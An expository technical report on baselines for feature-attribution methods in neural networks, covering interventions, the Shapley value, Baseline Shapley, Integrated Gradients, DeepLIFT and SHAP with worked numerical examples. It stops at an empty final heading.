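# Shapley-Style Baselines for Interventions on Neural Network Features

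## Features, interventions and the Shapley value

A neural network is a large mathematical function, and most of the numbers inside it carry no labels. To find out what one of those numbers contributes to an output, researchers replace it with another value, called the baseline, and measure how much the output changes. They do the same with the network's inputs. The baseline represents the absence of whatever they replaced, and the choice of baseline affects the size of the measured contribution and sometimes its sign. When several parts of a network act together, researchers also have to divide the credit among them. Many use the Shapley value, a sharing rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for games in which people gain by cooperating. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, combine a sharing rule of this kind with a baseline to give each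 part an attribution, which is a score for its share of the change in output.

### A network as a chain of computations

A network turns an input into an output in steps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three functions applied in turn:

$$X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} H_1 \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} H_2 \xrightarrow{\;f_3\;} Y$$

X is the input, such as the pixel values of an image. Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are lists of numbers that the network computes on the way. Nothing in the chain is random, so the same input always produces the same H₁, H₂ and Y. A researcher can therefore rerun the network with one number altered and know that any difference in the output comes from that alteration.

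An activation is the value that an internal part of the network takes on a given input. These parts come in several sizes, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys. A neuron is a single entry in one of the lists of numbers that the network computes, so its activation is one number. An attention head is a component of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It carries information from one position in a text to another, and its output is a list of numbers. A direction is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. The weights are not part of the original network, so researchers have to find them separately. They use directions because a single neuron often becomes active on several unrelated things, such as capitalised words and the names of animals, while a direction may track just one concept.

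In this report, a feature is anything whose value a researcher can replace and whose effect they can measure, including input variables, neurons, attention head outputs and directions in activation space. Some papers use the word more narrowly, for directions that track a single concept.

### Setting a value and observing one

An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value while the rest of the network computes as usual. It is written do(X = x), a notation from causal inference. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, define do(X = x) as replacing the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged.

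In their example, the season affects both the chance of rain and whether a garden sprinkler is on, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain. They can infer neither if they switched the sprinkler on by hand, because the season no longer determines the sprinkler's state, though the pavement still gets wet.

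The difference matters inside a network because many internal values rise and fall together. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations, but a probe can succeed on a neuron that has no influence on the output. Mueller and colleagues point out that units often correlate with a concept without passing on its effect, so probing alone produces false positives. Intervening on the neuron tests its influence directly.

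*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and should classify the pair as "true" only when both are 1. The output is the sum of its two neurons' activations minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true". On the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is −1.2 and the network correctly classifies the pair as "false". Forcing the first neuron to 1.34 while changing nothing else raises the output to 0.48, which changes the classification to "true".

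Mueller and colleagues give the general formula for such an effect:

$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here m is the output measure the researcher picked, x is the input and z is the feature. The feature takes the value z₁ on x without intervention, and the researcher sets it to z₂. For the two-neuron network, the effect is −1.2 − 0.48 = −1.68.

### Why a baseline is needed

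The network supplies z₁. It does not supply z₂, and no effect exists until somebody picks one.

Suppose a model scores flats at 3x, where x is the number of rooms, so a flat with four rooms scores 12. Setting x to 0 lowers the score by 12, so the rooms appear to support the output strongly. But if the average flat has five rooms and we set x to 5 instead, the score rises by 3, and the rooms appear to count against this flat. Both calculations are right because they measure the contribution, 3(x − b), against different baselines b. For this flat, the contribution changes sign at b = 4. The score alone does not determine which baseline someone wants to compare against.

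It is easy to choose a baseline without noticing. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, and people commonly report the coefficient times the value as an input's contribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares the input's value with zero.

Internal features raise the same problem, with less intuition to help. The weights that Geiger and colleagues publish for their network make it possible to work out what other replacements would have done to the first neuron on the input (0, 1):

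| Value put in | Where it comes from | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | convention | −0.86 | false |
| 0.30 | the neuron's average over the four possible inputs | −0.56 | false |
| 0.60 | its activation on (1, 1) | −0.26 | false |
| 0.94 | its activation on (1, 0) | 0.08 | true |
| 1.34 | the value in the published example | 0.48 | true |

A researcher who replaced this neuron's activation with zero or the average would report that the answer stayed the same, while one who used 0.94 would report that it reversed. The published value of 1.34 is also higher than any activation the neuron reaches on the four inputs, so using it puts the network in a state that never arises in ordinary use.

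An ablation is an intervention meant to remove a feature's contribution. Ablations commonly set the feature to zero, although a neuron's usual activation may be nonzero.

### From single removals to a sharing rule

A baseline specifies how to remove a feature, but not how to turn the results into one score per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats these as separate decisions. It covers 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features, and sorts them by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The simplest summary, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes it, compares the output with every feature present to the output with one feature missing.

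That summary is wrong when features work together. Chen and colleagues introduce the Shapley value with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose there are two employees. The profit is 0 with nobody at work, 10 with only employee 1, 20 with only employee 2, and 50 with both. When both are at work, sending employee 1 home reduces the profit by 50 − 20 = 30, and sending employee 2 home reduces it by 50 − 10 = 40. If the company paid each employee the amount it would lose in their absence, it would pay out 70 from a profit of 50. If it paid each what they could earn alone, it would distribute only 30. The two earn an extra 20 only by working together, which the total of 70 includes twice and the total of 30 leaves out.

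A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join the players already present, taken over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Employee 1 adds | Employee 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 2, then 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The shares are 20 and 30, which add up to 50. Each employee gets what they would earn alone plus half of the joint surplus.

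For any number of players, write N for the full set, n for its size, and v(S) for the amount that a coalition S, meaning any subset of the players, obtains. The function v is the value function; game theorists usually call it the characteristic function. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

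The bracket is i's marginal contribution, the amount i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With two players, both fractions are ½, which gives the averages in the table. With three players, the fractions are ⅓ for joining nobody, ⅙ for joining each one of the others alone, and ⅓ for joining both. Computing the sum requires v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is four for two players and more than a million for twenty.

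*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) illustrates the averaging with more players, using a parliament of 100 seats where a law needs 51 votes to pass. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the law and 0 if it cannot. If the large party arrives first or second, the coalition is still short of a majority. If it arrives fifth or sixth, the parties before it already have a majority. It turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it arrives third or fourth, which happens in a third of the orders. Its Shapley value is therefore ⅓, and each small party's is 2/15.

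### Four properties

The case for this rule over others rests on a theorem. In *A value for n-person games*, the 1953 paper, Shapley wrote down conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that exactly one division meets them. Serrano states them as four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), so the players divide the whole amount with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
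- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two.

Under the dummy property, a party can hold seats and still have zero value. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one seat each. Adding a one-seat party never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so the value of each one-seat party is zero. The party with 5 seats can form a majority with either large party, and it receives the same value as each of them.

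Shapley himself used three conditions, one of which combined efficiency with the dummy property. Sobolev gives the original wording in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Additivity is the condition least clearly about fairness, and Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience. In 1985 the economist H. P. Young derived the same formula without additivity or the dummy property, by requiring instead that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions.

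The Shapley value can give credit to a backup even when removing it alone changes nothing. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, analysed a market in which traders hold single gloves and a matched pair sells for a dollar. Suppose two traders have right gloves and one has a left. If either right-hand trader leaves, the other can still complete the pair, so a test that removes one trader at a time gives both of them zero. The Shapley value gives them a sixth of a dollar each and the left-hand trader two thirds, because it averages over the orders in which traders can join, and in some orders a right-hand trader completes the pair before the other arrives.

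### Absent players and absent features

All of this takes v as given, which is reasonable in a game. Shapley defines v(S) as the amount that a coalition S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, so we don't need to specify what absent players do. For example, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar regardless of what the other traders do.

A network has no equivalent. As Chen and colleagues write, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default". The function f₃ in the chain above needs a number in every slot of H₂ to produce an output, so no slot can be left empty. Cutting the neuron's connections doesn't solve this, because the next layer typically adds up weighted activations, and leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero. Aurell and Del Ferraro (2015), in *Causal analysis, Correlation-Response, and Dynamic cavity*, make the same distinction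 in a comparison with statistical physics. Physicists have a technique that removes a variable and all its interactions, whereas a do operation holds the variable at a constant whose value affects the result.

Before assigning credit to a network's features, one has to define the game, which includes choosing what replaces a feature when it is absent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations, argues that the ways of representing absence are not interchangeable, because each depends on assumptions about the data and the purpose of the explanation.

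We can rewrite the two-employee example as a network to show how much the shares depend on the values used to fill empty slots. Suppose the output is 10a + 20b + 20ab, and a and b are both 1, so the output is 50. If empty slots are filled with 0, the four coalitions produce 0, 10, 20 and 50, as in the company example, and the shares are again 20 for a and 30 for b. Now suppose we still fill a with 0 but fill b with 1, perhaps because b equals 1 for nearly everyone in the data. The output is 20 with both features absent, 50 with only a present, 20 with only b present, and 50 with both. Feature a receives 30 and b receives nothing. The shares add up to 30 rather than 50 because the network already outputs 20 with both features absent. If we measure each coalition's value relative to the output with both features absent, all four properties hold under either filling, so they give no reason to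 prefer one to the other.

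## From the Shapley value to attribution against a baseline

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares eight ways of turning a model into a game by filling in absent features. Most are variations on three methods: copying the missing values from one baseline, averaging over many baselines, and inferring the missing values from the remaining features.

### Three value functions

Write f for the model, x for the input to explain, N for the set of features, and x_S for the values that x has on a coalition S. The simplest rule copies every missing value from a second input x′, the baseline:

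$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the Shapley value of this game Baseline Shapley. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² at the input (2, 3), where the output is 2 × 9 = 18. Two different baselines give two different games:

| Features present | Output with baseline (0, 0) | Output with baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
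| neither | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 9 |
| both | 18 | 18 |

With the baseline (0, 0), each feature adds 0 if it arrives first and 18 if it arrives second, so each receives the average, 9. With the baseline (1, 1), x₁ adds 1 if it arrives first and 9 if second, for an average of 5, while x₂ adds 8 or 16, for an average of 12. In both cases the scores sum to f(input) − f(baseline), which is 18 − 0 = 18 for the first baseline and 18 − 1 = 17 for the second.

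If no single baseline seems right, one can draw baselines from a distribution D and average the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

The resulting scores are the averages of the Baseline Shapley scores over D. If D is a coin toss between the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1), x₁ gets a score of 7 and x₂ gets 10.5. These add up to 17.5, which is the output of 18 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi call this method Random Baseline Shapley. When D is the data distribution, Chen and colleagues call the scores marginal Shapley values.

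Conditional Shapley values use the present features to infer the absent ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose a model prices flats by number of rooms and floor area, and we want to explain its price for a one-room flat. When floor area is absent, the random-baseline rule fills it in with the area of a random flat from the data, which may be large. The conditional rule uses only one-room flats, so the area it fills in will usually be small. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two rules coincide when the features are statistically independent, which they seldom are in real data.

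### DeepLIFT

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the use of Shapley's rule on individual predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who sampled coalitions instead of evaluating all 2ⁿ of them. Their scores added up to the change from an expected output to the model's prediction. Methods designed for neural networks mostly started from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature moves slightly from its current value. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all features.

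Gradients fail to show an input's importance when the output has levelled off. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At the input (1, 1), both gradients are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, so both tests suggest that neither input matters.

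DeepLIFT measures differences from a reference input, its term for a baseline. It runs the network on the reference and compares every neuron's activation with its activation on the actual input. For each connection, it computes a multiplier, which is the contribution to a neuron's change divided by the change that produced it. It then combines the multipliers backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation combines gradients. The flat network contains a neuron h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), and its output is 1 − h. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the sum that goes into h falls by 2 while h falls by 1, so the multiplier is ½. Each input therefore receives ½, and the two shares add up to the output's rise from 0 to 1.

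DeepLIFT was developed without game theory, but in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee pointed out that it approximates Shapley values if including a feature means changing it from its reference value to its actual value. Shrikumar and colleagues used this connection to fix a flaw in their original rule. The flaw appears, for example, in a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). When i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 1, and both reference values are 0, the original rule attributes the entire output of 1 to i₂ and nothing to i₁, although neither input could raise the output on its own.

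The repaired rule, RevealCancel, splits the change going into the neuron into a positive part, here 5, and a negative part, here −1. It averages the effect of each part over the two possible orders. The positive part raises the neuron by 5 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its share is 4.5. The negative part has no effect if it comes first and lowers the neuron by 1 if it comes second, so its share is −0.5. Because the output subtracts the neuron's value, i₁ receives 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and i₂ receives 0.5. DeepLIFT thus uses Shapley's averaging over orders, but applies it to two parts within one neuron rather than to all the network's inputs. This keeps it fast but means it only approximates the Shapley values.

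### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the uniqueness theorem from game theory as well as the formula. They noticed that six existing methods, DeepLIFT among them, explain a prediction with the same kind of simple model:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ_i is the feature's attribution. Lundberg and Lee required three properties. The attributions and φ₀ should add up to the prediction. A missing feature should receive zero attribution. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution should not fall. They argued that only the Shapley values satisfy all three, and named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

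"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" defines SHAP values with the conditional value function. Because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, it also gives two simplifications. If the features are independent, an average over random baselines can replace the conditional expectation. If the model is also linear, a single baseline that holds each feature's mean can replace that average. A reader who sees "SHAP values" in a paper therefore needs to find out which value function the software computed.

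Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, finds the scores by regression. It evaluates the model on many coalitions and fits g to the results, giving most weight to very small and very large coalitions. The weights on the empty and full coalitions are infinite, so the fit must match those two exactly. In the two-feature game above with the baseline (1, 1), x₁ alone adds 1 and x₂ alone adds 8, but the two scores must add up to 17. The best fit splits the remaining 8 equally between them, which gives 5 and 12, as before.

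Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1 when both are present. In another, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 on a quiz and together earned $5 because their best score was 5. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. This is some evidence for Shapley's sharing rule, but it doesn't help in choosing a value function, because it was obvious in both stories what the absence of a symptom or a player meant.

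Deep SHAP, their faster version for neural networks, computes Shapley values for small components and combines them as DeepLIFT does. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the scores then depend on how the network is implemented. For example, suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃, with every input at 1 and every baseline value at 0. If it multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives those two inputs 1/4 each and x₃ 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Both networks compute the same function, so Baseline Shapley gives the same scores for both, 1/3 for each input.

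### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted scores that depend only on the function a network computes and that do not vanish where the output is flat. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input along a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

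$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For x₁x₂² with the baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂², or 9α², and its average over the line is 3. Since x₁ changes by 2, it receives 6. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, or 12α², which averages 4. Since x₂ changes by 3, it receives 12.

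With the baseline (1, 1), the line passes through (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The average gradient for x₁ is 13/3 and the distance is 1, so x₁ receives 4.33. For x₂ the average is 19/3 and the distance is 2, which gives 12.67.

| Baseline | Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | f(input) − f(baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Baseline Shapley | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 − 0 = 18 |
| (0, 0) | Integrated Gradients | 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 − 0 = 18 |
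| (1, 1) | Baseline Shapley | 5 | 12 | 17 | 18 − 1 = 17 |
| (1, 1) | Integrated Gradients | 4.33 | 12.67 | 17 | 18 − 1 = 17 |

All four pairs of scores pass the check on their sums, so we cannot use the check to choose a method or a baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), one method gives x₁ and x₂ equal scores and the other does not.

Integrated Gradients descends from a 1974 extension of the Shapley value by Robert Aumann and Shapley. Economists use it to divide the cost of a project among participants who demand different amounts, and it treats the participants as a mass of infinitely small players. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) gives the value of one such player, ds, as

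$$\int_0^1 \bigl[v(tI + ds) - v(tI)\bigr]\, dt$$

where tI is a perfect sample containing a proportion t of all the players. When a huge number of tiny players arrive in random order, those already present at any moment are close to a representative sample of the whole. If the players are small steps in the features' values, then halfway through the process every feature has moved about halfway from its baseline. That is why the method follows a straight line.

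Sundararajan and Najmi make the connection between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley precise by splitting each feature's change from baseline to input into m equal steps and treating every step as a player. For x₁x₂² with the baseline (0, 0), this gives x₁ a score of 6 + 3/m and x₂ a score of 12 − 3/m. One step per feature gives the Baseline Shapley scores of 9 and 9. Ten steps give 6.3 and 11.7, and as m grows the scores approach the Integrated Gradients scores of 6 and 12.

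The choice between the two methods is partly practical. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in 10,000! orders, whereas Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. The choice makes no difference on a linear model with a zero baseline, where *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both produce exact Shapley values. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) also found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's original rule behave very similarly in practice.

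### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Shapley's theorem guarantees one fair division for each value function. Researchers have cited the theorem as a reason to adopt their own attribution methods, but Sundararajan and Najmi argue that it cannot support this. The many ways of defining the game give very different scores, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" as a guide to choosing among them.

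The difficulty is that the theorem's conditions apply to v, whereas the user cares about f. The dummy property denies credit only to players who never change v, and v can depend on a feature that f ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two variables, x and y, and the model f = y²:

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (nearly zero) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
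| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

We want to explain the output of 25 at x = 5, y = 5. With neither variable known, the expected output is about 2.5. Learning that x = 5 identifies the first row, so the expected output rises to 25, as it does on learning that y = 5. Whichever variable comes first gets credit for the whole difference of 22.5, so conditional Shapley values give 11.25 to each, even though the model never uses x. Baseline Shapley gives x zero under any baseline, because changing x doesn't change f.

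The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi used lasso regression to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. Lasso produces a linear model and tends to set the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement kept nonzero coefficients. The other seven features could not affect any prediction, yet conditional Shapley values gave them credit, while baseline Shapley gave them none.

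Part of the trouble in the diabetes model came from estimation. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, then any one of them identifies that patient, and all ten features receive equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data would be enough to cause this. They tried treating nearby values as equal, which changed the scores, but they had no principled way to decide how close the values had to be. Better estimation would fix this problem, but unused variables would still receive credit, as they do in the table above, where we know all the probabilities exactly.

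Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, apart from some technical requirements, Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets a list of conditions stated in terms of f. Three of the conditions restate Shapley's properties for models: linearity, symmetry, and no credit for unused features. Another requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the scores unchanged. The last, demand monotonicity, requires that if f never decreases as a feature grows, raising that feature not lower its score.

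Integrated Gradients fails demand monotonicity. Consider min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and x₂ = 3. At x₁ = 2, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which scores 2. Raise x₁ to 5, and x₂ becomes the smaller input and takes everything, so the score of x₁ falls to 0. Baseline Shapley always splits the minimum equally, so the score of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum of 5 and 1. These are mistaken; their formula gives 0.5 each.)

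Replacing demand monotonicity with a condition called proportionality makes Integrated Gradients the unique method instead. Proportionality requires that scores be proportional to the features' values when f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. I doubt that most people have firm intuitions about which of these conditions an explanation should meet.

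Other methods also have the properties that Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients share. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, define a family of methods that switch features from baseline to input in groups and apply Integrated Gradients within each group. Groups of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and a single group of all the features gives Integrated Gradients. Schut and colleagues prove that the methods satisfy the same eight axioms for every group size, including linearity, symmetry and no credit for unused features.

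Later papers have also challenged some of the original proofs. Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three properties make a separate symmetry condition unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi give x₁x₂x₃ as a counterexample, again with inputs of 1 but now with features that are nearly always 0 in the data. A method that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives nearly all the credit to x₃. It meets the three properties but disagrees with the Shapley value, which gives each feature a third. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work criticised the original uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that other methods qualify if averages over several paths are allowed.

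Even a flawless uniqueness proof for either method would take the baseline x′ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose it as useful. To explain a refused loan, for instance, one can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant could change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and readers have to keep it in mind.

### Setting absent features or inferring them

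Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument against the conditional value function. It rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it, as with the garden sprinkler. Their example is a model f = x₁ that ignores x₂, in data where both features are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and always equal. For the input (1, 1), the two value functions give:

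| Features present | Conditional | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| neither | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | ¼ | ½ |
| Score of x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

If we observe that x₂ = 1, we can infer that x₁ = 1 too, so the conditional rule raises the expected output and gives x₂ credit. If we instead set x₂ to 1 by hand, we learn nothing about x₁, and the expected output stays at ½.

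One might reply that nobody knows what causes what among real-world features, so talk of interventions is premature. Janzing and colleagues answer by separating a feature of the world, such as a person's actual income, from the number that someone enters into the model. The number can be changed without changing the income. The output depends on the numbers alone, and the only causal fact we need is that the model's inputs cause its output. Setting the inputs in a coalition T while leaving the others to vary as usual then gives

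$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{N \setminus T})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the random-baseline value function with D as the data distribution. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software computed the right quantity, but their theory described it as an approximation to the wrong one. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of conditional expectations.

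Their experiments add less than the argument does. They compared the two kinds of score on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity, and found smaller errors for the random-baseline scores. But they took the correct score of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, the random-baseline rule computes exactly that when the sample is large enough, so its errors were bound to be smaller. The experiments do measure how far conditional scores differ from that standard when features are correlated.

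Random baselines can give different credit to two features that have the same value and that the model treats identically. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ and both features equal 2, but x₁ is usually 2 in the data while x₂ is 2 only half the time and 1 otherwise. Then x₂ receives more credit than x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output differs from the average output.

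### The objection from impossible inputs

Setting features independently can produce inputs that could never occur. In the example where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, Baseline Shapley with the baseline (0, 0) evaluates the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey point out that such points lie outside the data. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had already speculated that a network's responses to mixtures of input and baseline might distort the scores.

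If x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, the models f = x₁ and g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same output on all of it, so no amount of data could distinguish them. At (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives f the scores 1 and 0, and g the scores 11 and −10. These scores describe the formulas correctly, but they differ only because the formulas differ on inputs that never arise. Conditional Shapley values are ¼ and ¼ for both models. They depend only on inputs that can arise, so they cannot show which variable a model uses.

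Integrated Gradients avoids the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) because it moves all the features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black image as the baseline, it passes through darker versions of the picture, whereas Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic. However, the attributions from Integrated Gradients can still depend on how the function behaves off that line. For f and g, the gradients measure the effect of moving one feature without the other, so Integrated Gradients returns the same 11 and −10 for g.

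*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises a different objection, that setting features separately ignores how changing one may change another in the world outside the model. It proposes scores that include these indirect effects. More recently, *cc-Shapley* has used causal knowledge about the data to remove spurious associations from conditional Shapley values. For example, once we know that the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely, although the sprinkler has no effect on the weather. On several datasets, the correction made associations disappear or change sign. Both methods suit someone who wants to know about incomes or illnesses themselves and has a causal model of them. They do not refute Janzing and colleagues, who ask what the model does with the numbers it receives.

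People also ask that narrower question about a network's internal features. The network's computation supplies the causal structure, and a researcher can actually set an activation. The objection from impossible inputs still applies, since the resulting combination of activations may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any the network produced during training.

There is little evidence that people who use explanations benefit more from one value function than another. In a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found that none of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, although explanations made people more confident.

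### An average over interventions as the baseline

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, use interventions without Shapley's sharing rule. They set one input feature x_i to a value α, let the others vary, and compare the expected output with a baseline:

$$\text{attribution} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}_{x_i}$$

$$\text{baseline}_{x_i} = \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]\,\bigr]$$

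The baseline for each feature x_i is the average output from intervening on x_i across its range. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat every value between the feature's minimum and maximum as equally likely unless they know more about which interventions are likely. A feature that makes no difference to the expected output gets a score of zero.

In the earlier example of x₁x₂² at (2, 3), if x₁ varies evenly between 0 and 2 and x₂ varies evenly and independently between 0 and 3, the average of x₁ is 1 and the average of x₂² is 3. The average output is therefore 3. Setting x₁ to 2 raises the expected output to 6, so x₁ scores 3. Setting x₂ to 3 raises it to 9, so x₂ scores 6. The scores add up to 9, but the actual output of 18 exceeds the average by 15. The missing 6 comes from both features being high at the same time, which neither score includes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this gap,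 arguing that causal effects need not add up to the difference in output.

Averaging over every other feature takes many evaluations, so the method approximates the average. It evaluates the network once with the other features at their means, then adds a correction based on the curvature of the function and how much the features vary together. For x₁ = 2, the network's output with x₂ at its mean of 1.5 is 4.5, and the correction is 1.5. The total of 6 is exact because the function is quadratic in x₂, but for a real network it would be an estimate.

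One criticism of Integrated Gradients uses the function *y* = *ab* and the baseline (2, 2). The method gives *a* a score of about 3.5 at (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), which the critics call misleading because *a* has the same value and baseline both times. Yet raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when *b* is 5 and 100 when *b* is 100, so a score for one particular input should differ between the two. The critics' own method gives *a* the same score in both cases because it averages over *b*. That score describes how *a* typically affects the output, but it would be a poor guide to either prediction.

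Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that an ideal baseline would lie on the network's decision boundary, where its prediction is neutral. They chose an average instead because scores measured from a fixed point such as zero can change when a constant is added to all the inputs. The problem is that the baseline stays at zero when the inputs shift. If the baseline shifts by the same constant, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both give the same scores as before.

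## Choosing a neutral input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues thought that an ideal baseline would make the network's prediction neutral. Most users instead pick an input that seems empty to a person, such as a black image, a row of zeros or a blurred photograph. The network may still make a confident prediction on that input, so several recent methods look for a baseline that produces a neutral output.

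### Features that match the baseline

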